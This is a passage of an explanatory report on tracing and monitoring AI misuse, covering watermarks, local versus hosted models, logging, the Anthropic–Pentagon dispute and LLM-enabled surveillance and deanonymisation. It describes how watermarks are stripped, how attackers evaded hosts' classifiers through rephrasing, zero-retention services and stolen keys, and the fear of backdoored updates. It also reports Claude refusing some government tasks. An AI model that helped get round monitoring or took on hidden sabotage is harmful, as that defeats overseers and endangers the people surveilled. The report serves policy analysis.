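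A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies a model or its output. In one common method for text, a secret rule marks half the possible tokens as favoured at each step, and the software chooses those slightly more often. An ordinary passage of 200 tokens would contain about 100 favoured ones, so a passage with 140 almost certainly came from the watermarked model. But anyone who runs the model locally controls that software and can turn the rule off. Developers can instead train the signal into the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that quantisation, fine-tuning, merging and pruning (deleting less important weights) can make current versions of these watermarks undetectable.

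The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares tracing models to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though some criminals evade it by wearing gloves. According to the paper, the main obstacle is getting the sites that distribute models to adopt tracing methods. Casper and colleagues found no mention of these methods in the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, which suggests that developers aren't leading their adoption.

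Malware can contain evidence too. A program that queries a model while it runs has to contain its prompts and either the model or an address where it can reach one, and investigators who capture the program can read these. If the attacker used a model only to write the code, the malware may contain no trace of it. Attackers can also change the code quickly. A Russian espionage group had AI agents watch for security products that detected its malware, then modify and rebuild the malware until those products no longer detected it. A trace of an open model wouldn't identify the user, because anyone could have downloaded it.

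Cloud companies that run open models as a service are the closest substitute for the developer in monitoring use. The policy explainer *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* mentions them as a possible exception to its title. Such a company could link accounts and ban customers much as Anthropic does. But a banned customer can run the same weights through another cloud company or on a private machine, while someone banned from Claude has to regain access or accept a different model.

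Tse and colleagues recommend combining several indirect signals, including abuse that hosts find on similar closed models and altered versions of the open model that people publish. They accept that this won't close the gap in what developers can see, but think it could reveal whole classes of misuse.

Investigators sometimes discover that people are using local models because those people also use a hosted one. In OpenAI's "Peer Review" case, ChatGPT users worked on a surveillance tool that apparently ran on an open model. In another case, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". OpenAI learned from these reports of an effort that used locally run AI models and involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. ChatGPT had earlier refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister,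 and the reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it. A more careful user would have edited the reports on a local model, where OpenAI could not have seen them.

### Is hosted monitoring overrated?

A company can host a model and still be unable to see what people do with it, as Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows. Some companies offer zero data retention contracts, under which they don't keep prompts or replies after processing them. A classifier may still block a request as it arrives, but investigators have no record to review later.

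Attackers can exploit zero-retention services. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and it sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners.

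Resellers and thieves also make it harder for a host to know who is sending a request, because their traffic initially looks like a legitimate customer's. One account asking about viruses related to smallpox turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. A hacktivist who attacked European political organisations used only stolen API keys, the codes that give a program access to a paid service, for a month and mixed the attack traffic with that of the keys' owners. The attacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

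Sometimes the company hosting a model receives every request and still doesn't intervene. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to help write a report on suppressing dissent, then named ten private citizens for police control after the user rephrased the request. In another, it helped a local security bureau over many sessions, and no safeguard stopped it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, triggered no safeguards in a hacking test on the Firefox browser.

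Each host may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that attackers increasingly use several models. The dating network used one company's model for conversation, another's for suggested replies and a third for pictures, so Anthropic had to share its findings with the other companies. Hosts also can no longer see an operation once the attacker stops needing their model. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a national surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on a local model and kept operating.

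These cases show that a host's chance of detecting misuse can be much lower than 95%, and sometimes close to zero. But Anthropic and OpenAI did eventually find them, and could often describe them in considerable detail. The attackers also had to work to get around the monitoring, for example by stealing keys or opening fraudulent accounts, which users of a local model don't need to do. There is no public estimate of how many attackers are never caught, so the true detection rate is unknown.

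Better monitoring may only push attackers to other models. The virology platform, for example, fell back to a more permissive model. If an open model does the job nearly as well, switching to it takes an attacker little effort and removes the risk of a ban. Still, many attackers haven't switched. In June 2026 OpenAI reported banning two groups of accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to write short comments and make images attacking American technology policy. Chinese open models could probably have written such comments, and OpenAI said it couldn't determine why the groups had chosen an American service.

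## Who can see how a model is used inside a company or agency?

When the contract company moves its assistant to its own server, the model's developer no longer sees the lawyers' prompts, but the contract company can see more than before. It previously relied on the host to tell it which version of the model answered, whether a filter intervened and how long anyone kept the conversation. Now it decides these things itself and can record requests from every application that uses the model.

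Auditors, regulators, courts and the public can't directly observe how a company or agency uses a model, whether it is hosted or self-hosted, so they depend on records that others keep. An investigator can ask both the customer and the host for records of a hosted model's use. If the model is self-hosted, only the organization running it has those records, and it may be the one under investigation.

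The operator also has to build this monitoring. According to Markovic, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn companies running open-weight models that they may have to supply security controls a provider would otherwise handle. A company can supply those controls only for the models it knows about.

### Models on employees' laptops

Companies usually catch unapproved use of AI by monitoring the traffic that leaves their network. When an employee opens ChatGPT, the laptop looks up the site's address and connects to it. The company's security software can recognise the site's name, block the connection or record how much data the employee sent. Many companies also install their own certificate on staff laptops, which lets the software decrypt the traffic and search it for confidential text.

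Software that monitors a company's network has almost nothing to inspect when an employee runs a model on a laptop. The employee downloads a file of a few gigabytes once, perhaps at home. After that, prompts pass between two programs on the same machine and never cross the network. To find the model, the company needs software on the laptop that looks for programs such as Ollama, large GGUF files or an unusually busy graphics chip. The company can also allow only approved programs to run. Neither measure covers a laptop that the employee owns.

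A local model may be a better choice than a free chatbot for confidentiality, but it also makes fraud harder to notice. If an employee used a local model to forge letters in suppliers' names giving a new bank account number, the company would have to spot the letters in its email system or question the new number before paying.

Surveys suggest that unapproved use of AI at work is common. Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 *Work Trend Index*, a survey of 31,000 knowledge workers in 31 countries, found that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools, though some of their employers may not have objected. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, almost half of the employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that broke company policy. Both surveys relied on self-reports, and neither gave a separate figure for models running on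 employees' machines.

### What a useful log holds

Suppose a sentence hidden on page 40 of a supplier's contract causes an AI assistant to email other suppliers' prices to a stranger. If the company logged only the question a lawyer had asked the assistant, investigators would find an innocent request about renewal dates. They would also need the contract text that the search software added to the model's input, the email request that the model produced, and a record of whether the application sent the email.

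| What the log records | What an investigator can learn from it | What it costs to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Model file's hash, chat template and settings | Which model answered, and whether somebody had changed it | Very little |
| User and application | Who made the request, or whose login a thief used | Managers can monitor individual employees |
| Full input and reply | Whether an instruction came from the user or from a document | A second copy of confidential text |
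| Tool calls, their results and any human approval | What the model did, as opposed to what it wrote | Results may include passwords or customer data |
| Documents and database entries read | What an attacker or employee could have taken | Shows who is working on which deal |

Storage is a small part of the cost. If 500 employees each ask 20 questions a day, and each question brings in 40 kilobytes of contract text, the log grows by

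500 × 20 × 40 kilobytes = 400 megabytes a day,

or about 100 gigabytes in a working year. The greater cost is the risk of theft. After a few months the log would contain the clauses that mattered most to the company, together with the names of the people who asked about them.

The company can reduce this risk by recording each document's identifier and hash instead of its text, as long as it keeps the documents themselves. It can also delete full prompts after a few weeks, though later investigators will then have less evidence. It should send the log to a separate machine where neither the model's tools nor the server's usual administrators can alter it. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over the server can erase the log.

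Employees may also object to logging, since people ask an assistant things they might not ask a manager. In Germany, a works council has a say before an employer introduces software that can monitor staff. Courts can also demand the records. In May 2025 a US judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. A company that runs its own model could face a similar order, but it can't hand over records it never made. A company that fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to log less than its auditors would like.

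Regulation can require organisations to keep records of how a model is used. The EU's AI Act requires those that use high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Models on classified networks

Defence and intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive work on networks separate from the internet. Some are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to any outside network, and staff bring files in through a controlled transfer. An agency can bring in an open-weight model this way without the developer knowing. The developer of a closed model has to supply a copy, often through a cloud company or defence contractor that runs the isolated system.

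*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes one such arrangement in unusual detail. It concerns Claude Gov, the models Anthropic makes for national security customers. The U.S. Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used them through other companies' platforms since March 2025.

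Anthropic trains each model and hands it over. Cloud companies and the department then test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, comparing its answers with earlier baselines and with people's answers. Once the department approves and installs the model, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model doesn't change by itself, so Anthropic would have to train a replacement to change its behaviour, and the replacement would go through the same tests. Software on the system gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block requests, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

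Much of this account comes from Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in showing how little the company controls. But the government offered no evidence against it and dropped its own claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to installed models. The department and its contractors run the system, so they can record uses of the model that the developer can't see.

A model keeps the refusals trained into its weights wherever it is run. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of the agency's prompts because it was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to resolve the problem.

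### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for defence work allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and assist offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these prohibitions and couldn't see whether the defence department obeyed them.

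In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted to keep these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company was also concerned that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

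In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

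The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised that wider ban. In early March the department issued formal designations under two laws. One of those laws allows challenges only in the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued there as well as in California.

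Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, set out the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that the military would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government's lawyers later dropped the claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver an updated model that it had secretly altered.

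### The August and September rulings

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on the other designation (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

| | California, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
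| Whose actions count as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" a system | Much the same, or extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Was Anthropic such a risk? | No; the law concerns covert acts, and its position was public | Yes; its restrictions left the department unsure that Claude would perform |
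| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The department excluded it for refusing a contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic got no chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |

The difference in wording explains part of the split. A supplier that openly insists on its terms is hard to describe as an adversary planning sabotage, but it is a person who shapes how its product behaves. The majority relied on that idea, finding that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that even the broader law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026,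 *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

On free speech, the courts disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin pointed to the timing and to Hegseth's complaints about Anthropic's "arrogance" and rhetoric. She also found evidence that the stated reasons were a pretext. The day after the department finalised the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and the government later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work. Hegseth had also skipped steps that the department's rules required, including a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, and Lin found no sign that anyone had considered milder measures.

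The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business elsewhere, because she found that eight other agencies acted unlawfully in following Trump's order. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive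 in three major cases since 2018.

### Is a vendor's influence a security risk?

The Pentagon's case is strongest without the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running system. Elected officials and their appointees are responsible for military decisions, and a supplier's terms can limit those decisions beyond what the law requires. The terms can also be unclear at critical moments. The appeals court noted a dispute over whether Anthropic's prohibitions covered the use of Claude in an ongoing operation overseas. Michael said Anthropic had told the department that getting an exception would require calling the company in real time.

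The department also can't tell from a model's weights whether it will obey. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles, and the D.C. Circuit found that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A commander might reasonably prefer a less capable model to one that could refuse at a critical moment.

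Anthropic's best reply is that it stated its limits openly and had no hidden control. The department had worked under the same two restrictions for two years, given the company a top-secret clearance and praised its product. The department could also test every model and choose another supplier. Claude's use in the disputed operation had become an issue after an Anthropic executive questioned another vendor about it, but Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic didn't object to that use. The refusals at the CDC, which the government's lawyers cited repeatedly in California, came from the commercial version of Claude.

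The fear of a secretly altered update has some technical basis. Nobody can test a model for every possible trigger, so the department's evaluations couldn't rule out sabotage in a new version. The same is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. The only difference was that the government distrusted the company. Whether public disagreement makes secret sabotage more likely is a judgement about people, and neither court had evidence that Anthropic had ever tried it. If the government treats openness about a model's limits as a warning sign, other vendors may say less about the limits of theirs.

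The designation also left a gap if the worry was sabotage. In the California case, government lawyers said the designation would not stop a contractor from using a generally licensed copy of Claude to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A secretly altered model could put flaws in that software. The lawyers added that the department could prohibit such use separately.

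An open-weight model would free the department from a vendor's terms and let it train away unwanted refusals. It would not remove the influence of whoever trained the model, and many of the leading open models come from China.

### What the public can find out

Even if the department had accepted Anthropic's restrictions, the company could not have discovered a breach. Someone in government, or an outsider with access to government records, would have had to find it. The United States has several tools for this, but most are weakest in national security matters.

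Since 2020, federal agencies have had to publish inventories of the ways they use AI. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses. An entry typically describes a system's purpose and stage of development, so a reader can learn that an agency has a tool for searching case files but not what its staff search for. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish inventories, and other agencies can leave out national security systems.

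Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can interview staff and demand internal records, including classified ones if they have the clearance. But the defence secretary can stop the department's inspector general from examining sensitive operations or intelligence matters if the secretary considers this necessary for national security, although Congress must be told. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen of them, including the Defense Department's. Even inspectors who get access depend on whatever logs someone chose to keep.

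A contract can make some of a model's use visible. An agency could require its contractor to log every tool call, keep the records for a fixed time and let an independent auditor inspect them. A vendor could ask for the same terms in return for lifting its restrictions. Hegseth's January order concerned what the department may do with a model, and a promise to use it lawfully doesn't create a record of whether the department kept that promise. An agency that downloads open weights may have no contract with the developer, only a licence that the developer can't easily enforce.

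The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve records of official business, but whether a prompt counts as a record depends on its content, and agencies can soon delete material of short-term value. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request what remains, but agencies may withhold properly classified information, as well as law enforcement techniques if disclosure could help people evade the law. Someone who suspects that an agency used a model to monitor them may therefore be unable to get proof, and without proof may be unable to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was certain, or nearly certain, to intercept their communications.

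Congressional committees can question agencies about classified programmes in closed session, but the public rarely learns the answers. The public learned more when Anthropic sued after losing government business, because the lawsuit put emails, contract terms and a description of Claude Gov's monitoring into the public record. If an agency runs an open-weight model itself, there may be no vendor with a reason to sue or documents to disclose.

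## How do locally run models extend surveillance?

Governments and companies have long been able to collect more messages than they could read. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people in 1989 to watch a country of 16 million. Language models now do some of that reading at very little cost, and an agency that runs a model on its own machines can do so without revealing to an outside company what it is looking for. The evidence comes from a few exposed operations, procurement notices and experiments, and doesn't show how common the practice is.

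### The work that needed human readers

Schneier (2023) distinguishes surveillance from spying in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*. Surveillance in this narrow sense means gathering facts about people, such as where they went and whom they called. Computers took over most of that work long ago. Spying means finding out what people said. An agency could tap a phone, but someone still had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them.

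Automated text censorship relied mainly on lists of forbidden words, according to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024). A list that includes "protest" catches a film review that uses the word, but misses "let's all walk past the town hall on Sunday". An officer using a language model can ask in ordinary words for every message that invites people to a public gathering, and for a one-line summary of each. Schneier notes in *AI and Spying* (2026) that a model can also sort millions of conversations by topic.

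Face recognition is an older technology that identifies people by comparing faces on camera with stored faces. According to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), Chinese police were already using it together with phone trackers in the 2010s, and in 2022 they traced even lockdown protesters who had covered their faces. The study was written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that the Australian government set up. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, instead describes what is happening in a picture. It could turn a day of footage into sentences such as "four people unroll a banner outside the court", which an officer can then search. To learn who the four people are, the police would still need face recognition or phone records.

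Models also translate, so an agency can monitor languages that few of its staff speak. They are worse at less widely spoken languages. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models couldn't effectively monitor Uyghur, Tibetan or Mongolian, and that the Chinese government was funding laboratories to build models that could. Models can also compare details from different accounts to judge whether they belong to the same person. Investigators used to do that by hand, usually for important targets.

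### What a million messages cost

Suppose an agency intercepts a million messages a day of about 200 tokens each, or 200 million tokens in total. It asks a model for a ten-token verdict on each message, which adds 10 million tokens of output. DeepSeek (2026) released a suitable open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in September. The price list of one company that hosts it, Doubleword's *Models & Pricing*, gives $0.15 per million tokens of input and $0.60 per million of output. The day's reading would cost

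200 × $0.15 + 10 × $0.60 = $36.

This assumes that the agency turns off the model's step-by-step reasoning, since reasoning would produce much more output, and puts many messages in each request to avoid repeating its instructions for each one.

A person who reads 250 words a minute needs about 36 seconds to read a 150-word message. Reading a million of them would take 10,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 1,250 people. In the job advertisements that Ryan and colleagues collected, Chinese companies most often offered content reviewers the equivalent of $420 to $840 a month, or about $19 to $38 per working day.

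| Who reads the million messages | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| 1,250 people at Chinese content reviewers' pay | $24,000 to $48,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at Doubleword, with immediate answers | $36 |
| The same model at Doubleword, with answers within 24 hours | $19 |
| GPT-6 Luna, a closed model that OpenAI hosts | $25 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a rented server with eight graphics chips, assuming $3 per chip per hour | $576 |

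The Luna figure uses OpenAI's listed rates for its work and programming products. The server in the last row is the kind that vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* recommends for a model whose file is about 511 gigabytes. A million messages a day is about 2,300 tokens a second, so the server could probably handle far more for the same money. At this volume, however, running the model locally costs more than paying a host. An agency could use a smaller model on cheaper hardware, but that model would probably make more mistakes.

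Checking those mistakes can cost more than running the model. If it wrongly flags 1% of the messages, people have to reread 10,000 a day, which takes 100 hours and costs $240 to $480 at the same wages. Companies still need people for harder judgements. Ryan and colleagues found Chinese employers advertising for reviewers with "political acumen", because models struggle with satire, coded speech and sudden changes in what the authorities consider sensitive.

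Video costs more to analyze than text. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses up to 1,024 tokens per image, so one frame a minute from one camera comes to about 1.5 million tokens a day. Processing those frames and writing a 50-token description of each would cost about 26 cents a day at Doubleword's text prices. Shanghai's Pudong district had connected at least 290,000 cameras to its city management system by 2021. Doing the same for all of them would cost about $77,000 a day and would still miss almost everything that happened between frames.

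### What an agency gains by running the model itself

Running a model locally doesn't save money here, so its main advantage is control. No host can enforce terms against mass surveillance, log the agency's queries or cut off access. The platform for Mali's intelligence service kept running after Anthropic banned its builder because no host could cut it off. The agency can also use a local model on wiretaps, police files or classified reports that it may not be allowed to send to an outside company.

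Customers can get some of these advantages from closed models too. Baidu sells a censorship system that clients can install on their own servers, and Ryan and colleagues say this makes it attractive to state-linked customers. The Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic over limits that included a ban on mass domestic surveillance. In May 2026, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, it announced agreements with eight other companies to use their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". A company that supplies a closed model can negotiate conditions before handing it over, but an agency can download open weights without asking anyone.

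### The "Peer Review" case

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users were promoting a social media monitoring tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the sales material, the tool collected posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit and looked for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights demonstrations. The users had ChatGPT proofread claims that the results went to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

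One user also asked ChatGPT to fix the tool's code. The code most often referenced Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight Meta model small enough to run on a laptop, running through Ollama. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Finds Evidence AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT*, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said the company hadn't found an AI-powered surveillance tool of this kind before.

This is good evidence that somebody was building and selling such a tool, but much weaker evidence that anyone used it. OpenAI couldn't verify the sales claims and didn't know whether, where or how the code ran. It suggested that operators of open-source models could help assess the tool's impact, but if the tool ran through Ollama on its makers' own computers, the makers were the operators. OpenAI learned of the project only because the makers had also used ChatGPT for debugging and sales copy, and an open model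 could have done both.

### Chinese police, prisons and censors

Many Chinese agencies advertise their use of open-weight models. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek-R1 to the system that combines the city's data. That month the police in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, described a DeepSeek-based platform that analysed suspects' movements and vehicles using data from cameras and other sensors. The prison administration in Fujian province reported using DeepSeek to link prisoners' characteristics, family backgrounds and communication records and to predict trends in their behaviour.

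Ryan and colleagues drew these examples from official posts, procurement documents and state media. Such sources are better evidence of what agencies want and buy than of what works, because officials have reason to look modern and vendors have reason to exaggerate. The researchers acknowledge that some of the abilities may be only marketing, and they consider generative AI's role in the city systems to be at an early stage.

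It is rarely clear from the announcements whether a model runs locally. In a clearer case, China Mobile's Tibet branch issued a procurement notice in September 2025 seeking help to move a Tibetan-language model onto servers with Huawei chips, but the notice did not include the model's intended use. A state-funded laboratory at Minzu University of China in Beijing, which develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, is more explicit about its purpose. It plans a platform for the "prevention and control" of public opinion and wants to cover neighbouring countries as well, where many people speak some of the same languages.

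### Police and border agencies in democracies

Agencies in democracies have adopted language models too, but the public record seldom identifies the model or where it runs. In March 2024 the U.S. Department of Homeland Security announced a pilot that would use open-source technology to help its investigators search and summarise their own reports. The pilot shows interest in open tools, though for files the agency already held. A year later Axios, citing officials, reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for signs of support for Hamas. The report does not show that the model would run locally.

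American agencies also buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, in some cases without the warrant they would need to demand the same data from a phone company. Locally run models make these purchases more useful because they can read the files, so an agency no longer needs an analyst for every one.

Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which AI agents replace the staff of the U.S. tax agency and its leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each agent might behave properly without being told why it had received a particular name. Human employees, who read the news and talk to one another, may notice a pattern, and some would refuse or tell a journalist. A company hosting the agents might also notice the pattern, but if the agency ran them itself, only the people giving the orders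 might see the whole list.

Human staff don't always catch AI errors. In January 2026 the head of West Midlands Police in England told members of Parliament that an intelligence report on visiting football supporters had mentioned a match that never took place. Microsoft's Copilot, a hosted assistant, had produced the error, and nobody removed it before the report influenced a decision to ban the supporters.

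### Employers

Employers often have a legal right to read messages on their own systems but have rarely had the staff to do so. CNBC reported in February 2024 that large American companies, including Walmart and Starbucks, were using software from Aware to analyse employees' chat messages for mood and misconduct. Aware said it held data from more than three million employees. This is fairly strong evidence that AI workplace monitoring was already common at large firms, although Aware was an outside vendor with its own models. Ryan and colleagues report that in China, Tencent sells a system that can check group chats, nicknames and internal announcements on office platforms for prohibited content.

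A company with its own model doesn't need such a vendor. If the contract company's employees send 100,000 messages a day, the assistant that searches contracts could also score every message for signs of union organising. This would cost about $4 a day at Doubleword's prices, and might add almost nothing to the cost of running the company's existing server. No published case documents an employer doing this with a self-hosted model, but it would be hard for outsiders to detect. Employees might learn of it from a works council, a court case or a colleague who maintains the server.

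Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidance limits the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't cover inferring mood from written messages, though data protection law still applies.

### Identifying anonymous writers

People who post under invented names often reveal their city, job or age a little at a time. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues tested how much a model could infer from comments by 520 Reddit users, whose profiles people had labelled with attributes such as location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labelling. Models can also identify a writer's native language, which usually takes an expert, according to MIT Technology Review's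 *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026).

Identifying someone takes more than guessing their city and occupation. In 2025, Du and colleagues used four cooperating AI agents to extract personal details with 85% to 92% accuracy, but still searched LinkedIn by hand to connect those details to real people. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues automated that step in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026).

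Researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave each profile to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The users had not tried to hide, so they were probably easier to find than most anonymous writers.

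A second test used partly redacted interviews in which scientists discussed their work with AI. The agent proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists. The researchers had no answer key, so they checked each match against published work and judged nine correct.

To search at a larger scale, the researchers used a cheaper method. A model summarised each account, and another program turned the summary into a list of numbers, with similar people getting similar lists. For each of 987 LinkedIn profiles, the program picked the 100 most similar of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model chose the best candidate or none, and a stronger model scored how likely the match was, so an attacker could discard low-scoring matches. With the cutoff set so that 99% of the remaining matches were right, the method identified 45.1% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

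The results depended heavily on how much each person had revealed. The researchers also split each Reddit user's posts about films into two artificial accounts and tried to match them. At the same 99% standard, they matched only 2.8% of users. When they allowed one match in ten to be wrong, they matched 3.1% of users whose two accounts had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Lermen and colleagues also summarise work by Nyffenegger and colleagues, who found that even the best models struggled to name people in anonymised court decisions.

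All these matching tests guaranteed that each person was somewhere among the candidates. Real investigators can't assume that, and false matches multiply when most of the accounts belong to people who aren't in the database. Let *π* be the share of accounts with a true match, *T* the share of those that the system names correctly, and *M* the share of those that it names wrongly. Let *F* be the share of unmatched accounts to which it gives a name anyway. The share of its answers that are right is

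*πT* ÷ (*πT* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

Suppose police check 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to people in their database. The system correctly names 500 of those 1,000 and gives no name for the rest. If it also names 1% of the other 99,000 accounts, it produces 990 false matches, and only about a third of the names it gives are correct.

A cautious attacker can require a higher score and accept fewer answers. Lermen and colleagues estimated that this would still find at least 9% of the matchable people, with 90% of answers right, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. However, they had only 5,000 unmatched accounts to test on. Even if none of those produced a false match, the true false-match rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.06%. At that rate, a search of a million accounts with 100 real matches could return nine correct names and 600 wrong ones.

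A false match does more harm when officers can't question it. According to Ryan and colleagues, early versions of Xinjiang's police data platform wrongly classed some people as high risk, and police had orders to follow the platform anyway.

The large matching experiments used hosted models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, so they don't measure how well an open-weight model would do. Today's open models are probably at least as capable as the ones used. Running a model locally removes the host's ability to block this use, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that hosts could block it reliably, because each step looks like harmless summarising, searching or ranking.

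### Scanning on people's own phones

End-to-end encryption prevents governments from searching messages with a model on a central server, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. Client-side scanning gets around this by checking messages or photos on the phone itself, before encryption or after decryption, and reporting suspicious ones. It also uses the phone owners' computing power instead of the authorities'.

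Apple proposed a limited form of on-device scanning in August 2021. Before uploading a photo to Apple's cloud, an iPhone would compute the photo's fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprints of known child abuse images. Apple's staff would review an account after about 30 matches. Within weeks, researchers extracted the fingerprinting model from Apple's software and made harmless images whose fingerprints matched those of unrelated pictures. Apple replied that the extracted model wasn't the final version, and abandoned the plan in December 2022.

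In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), fourteen security researchers, including Abelson and Anderson, argued against scanning phones in general. Their main objection was that nothing in the technology limits it to detecting child abuse material. A government could demand that phones also scan for other fingerprints, such as those of a banned cartoon, and owners couldn't tell what their phones were scanning for. The researchers also pointed out that anyone with a phone can study the scanner and learn to evade it, a weakness that other on-device models share.

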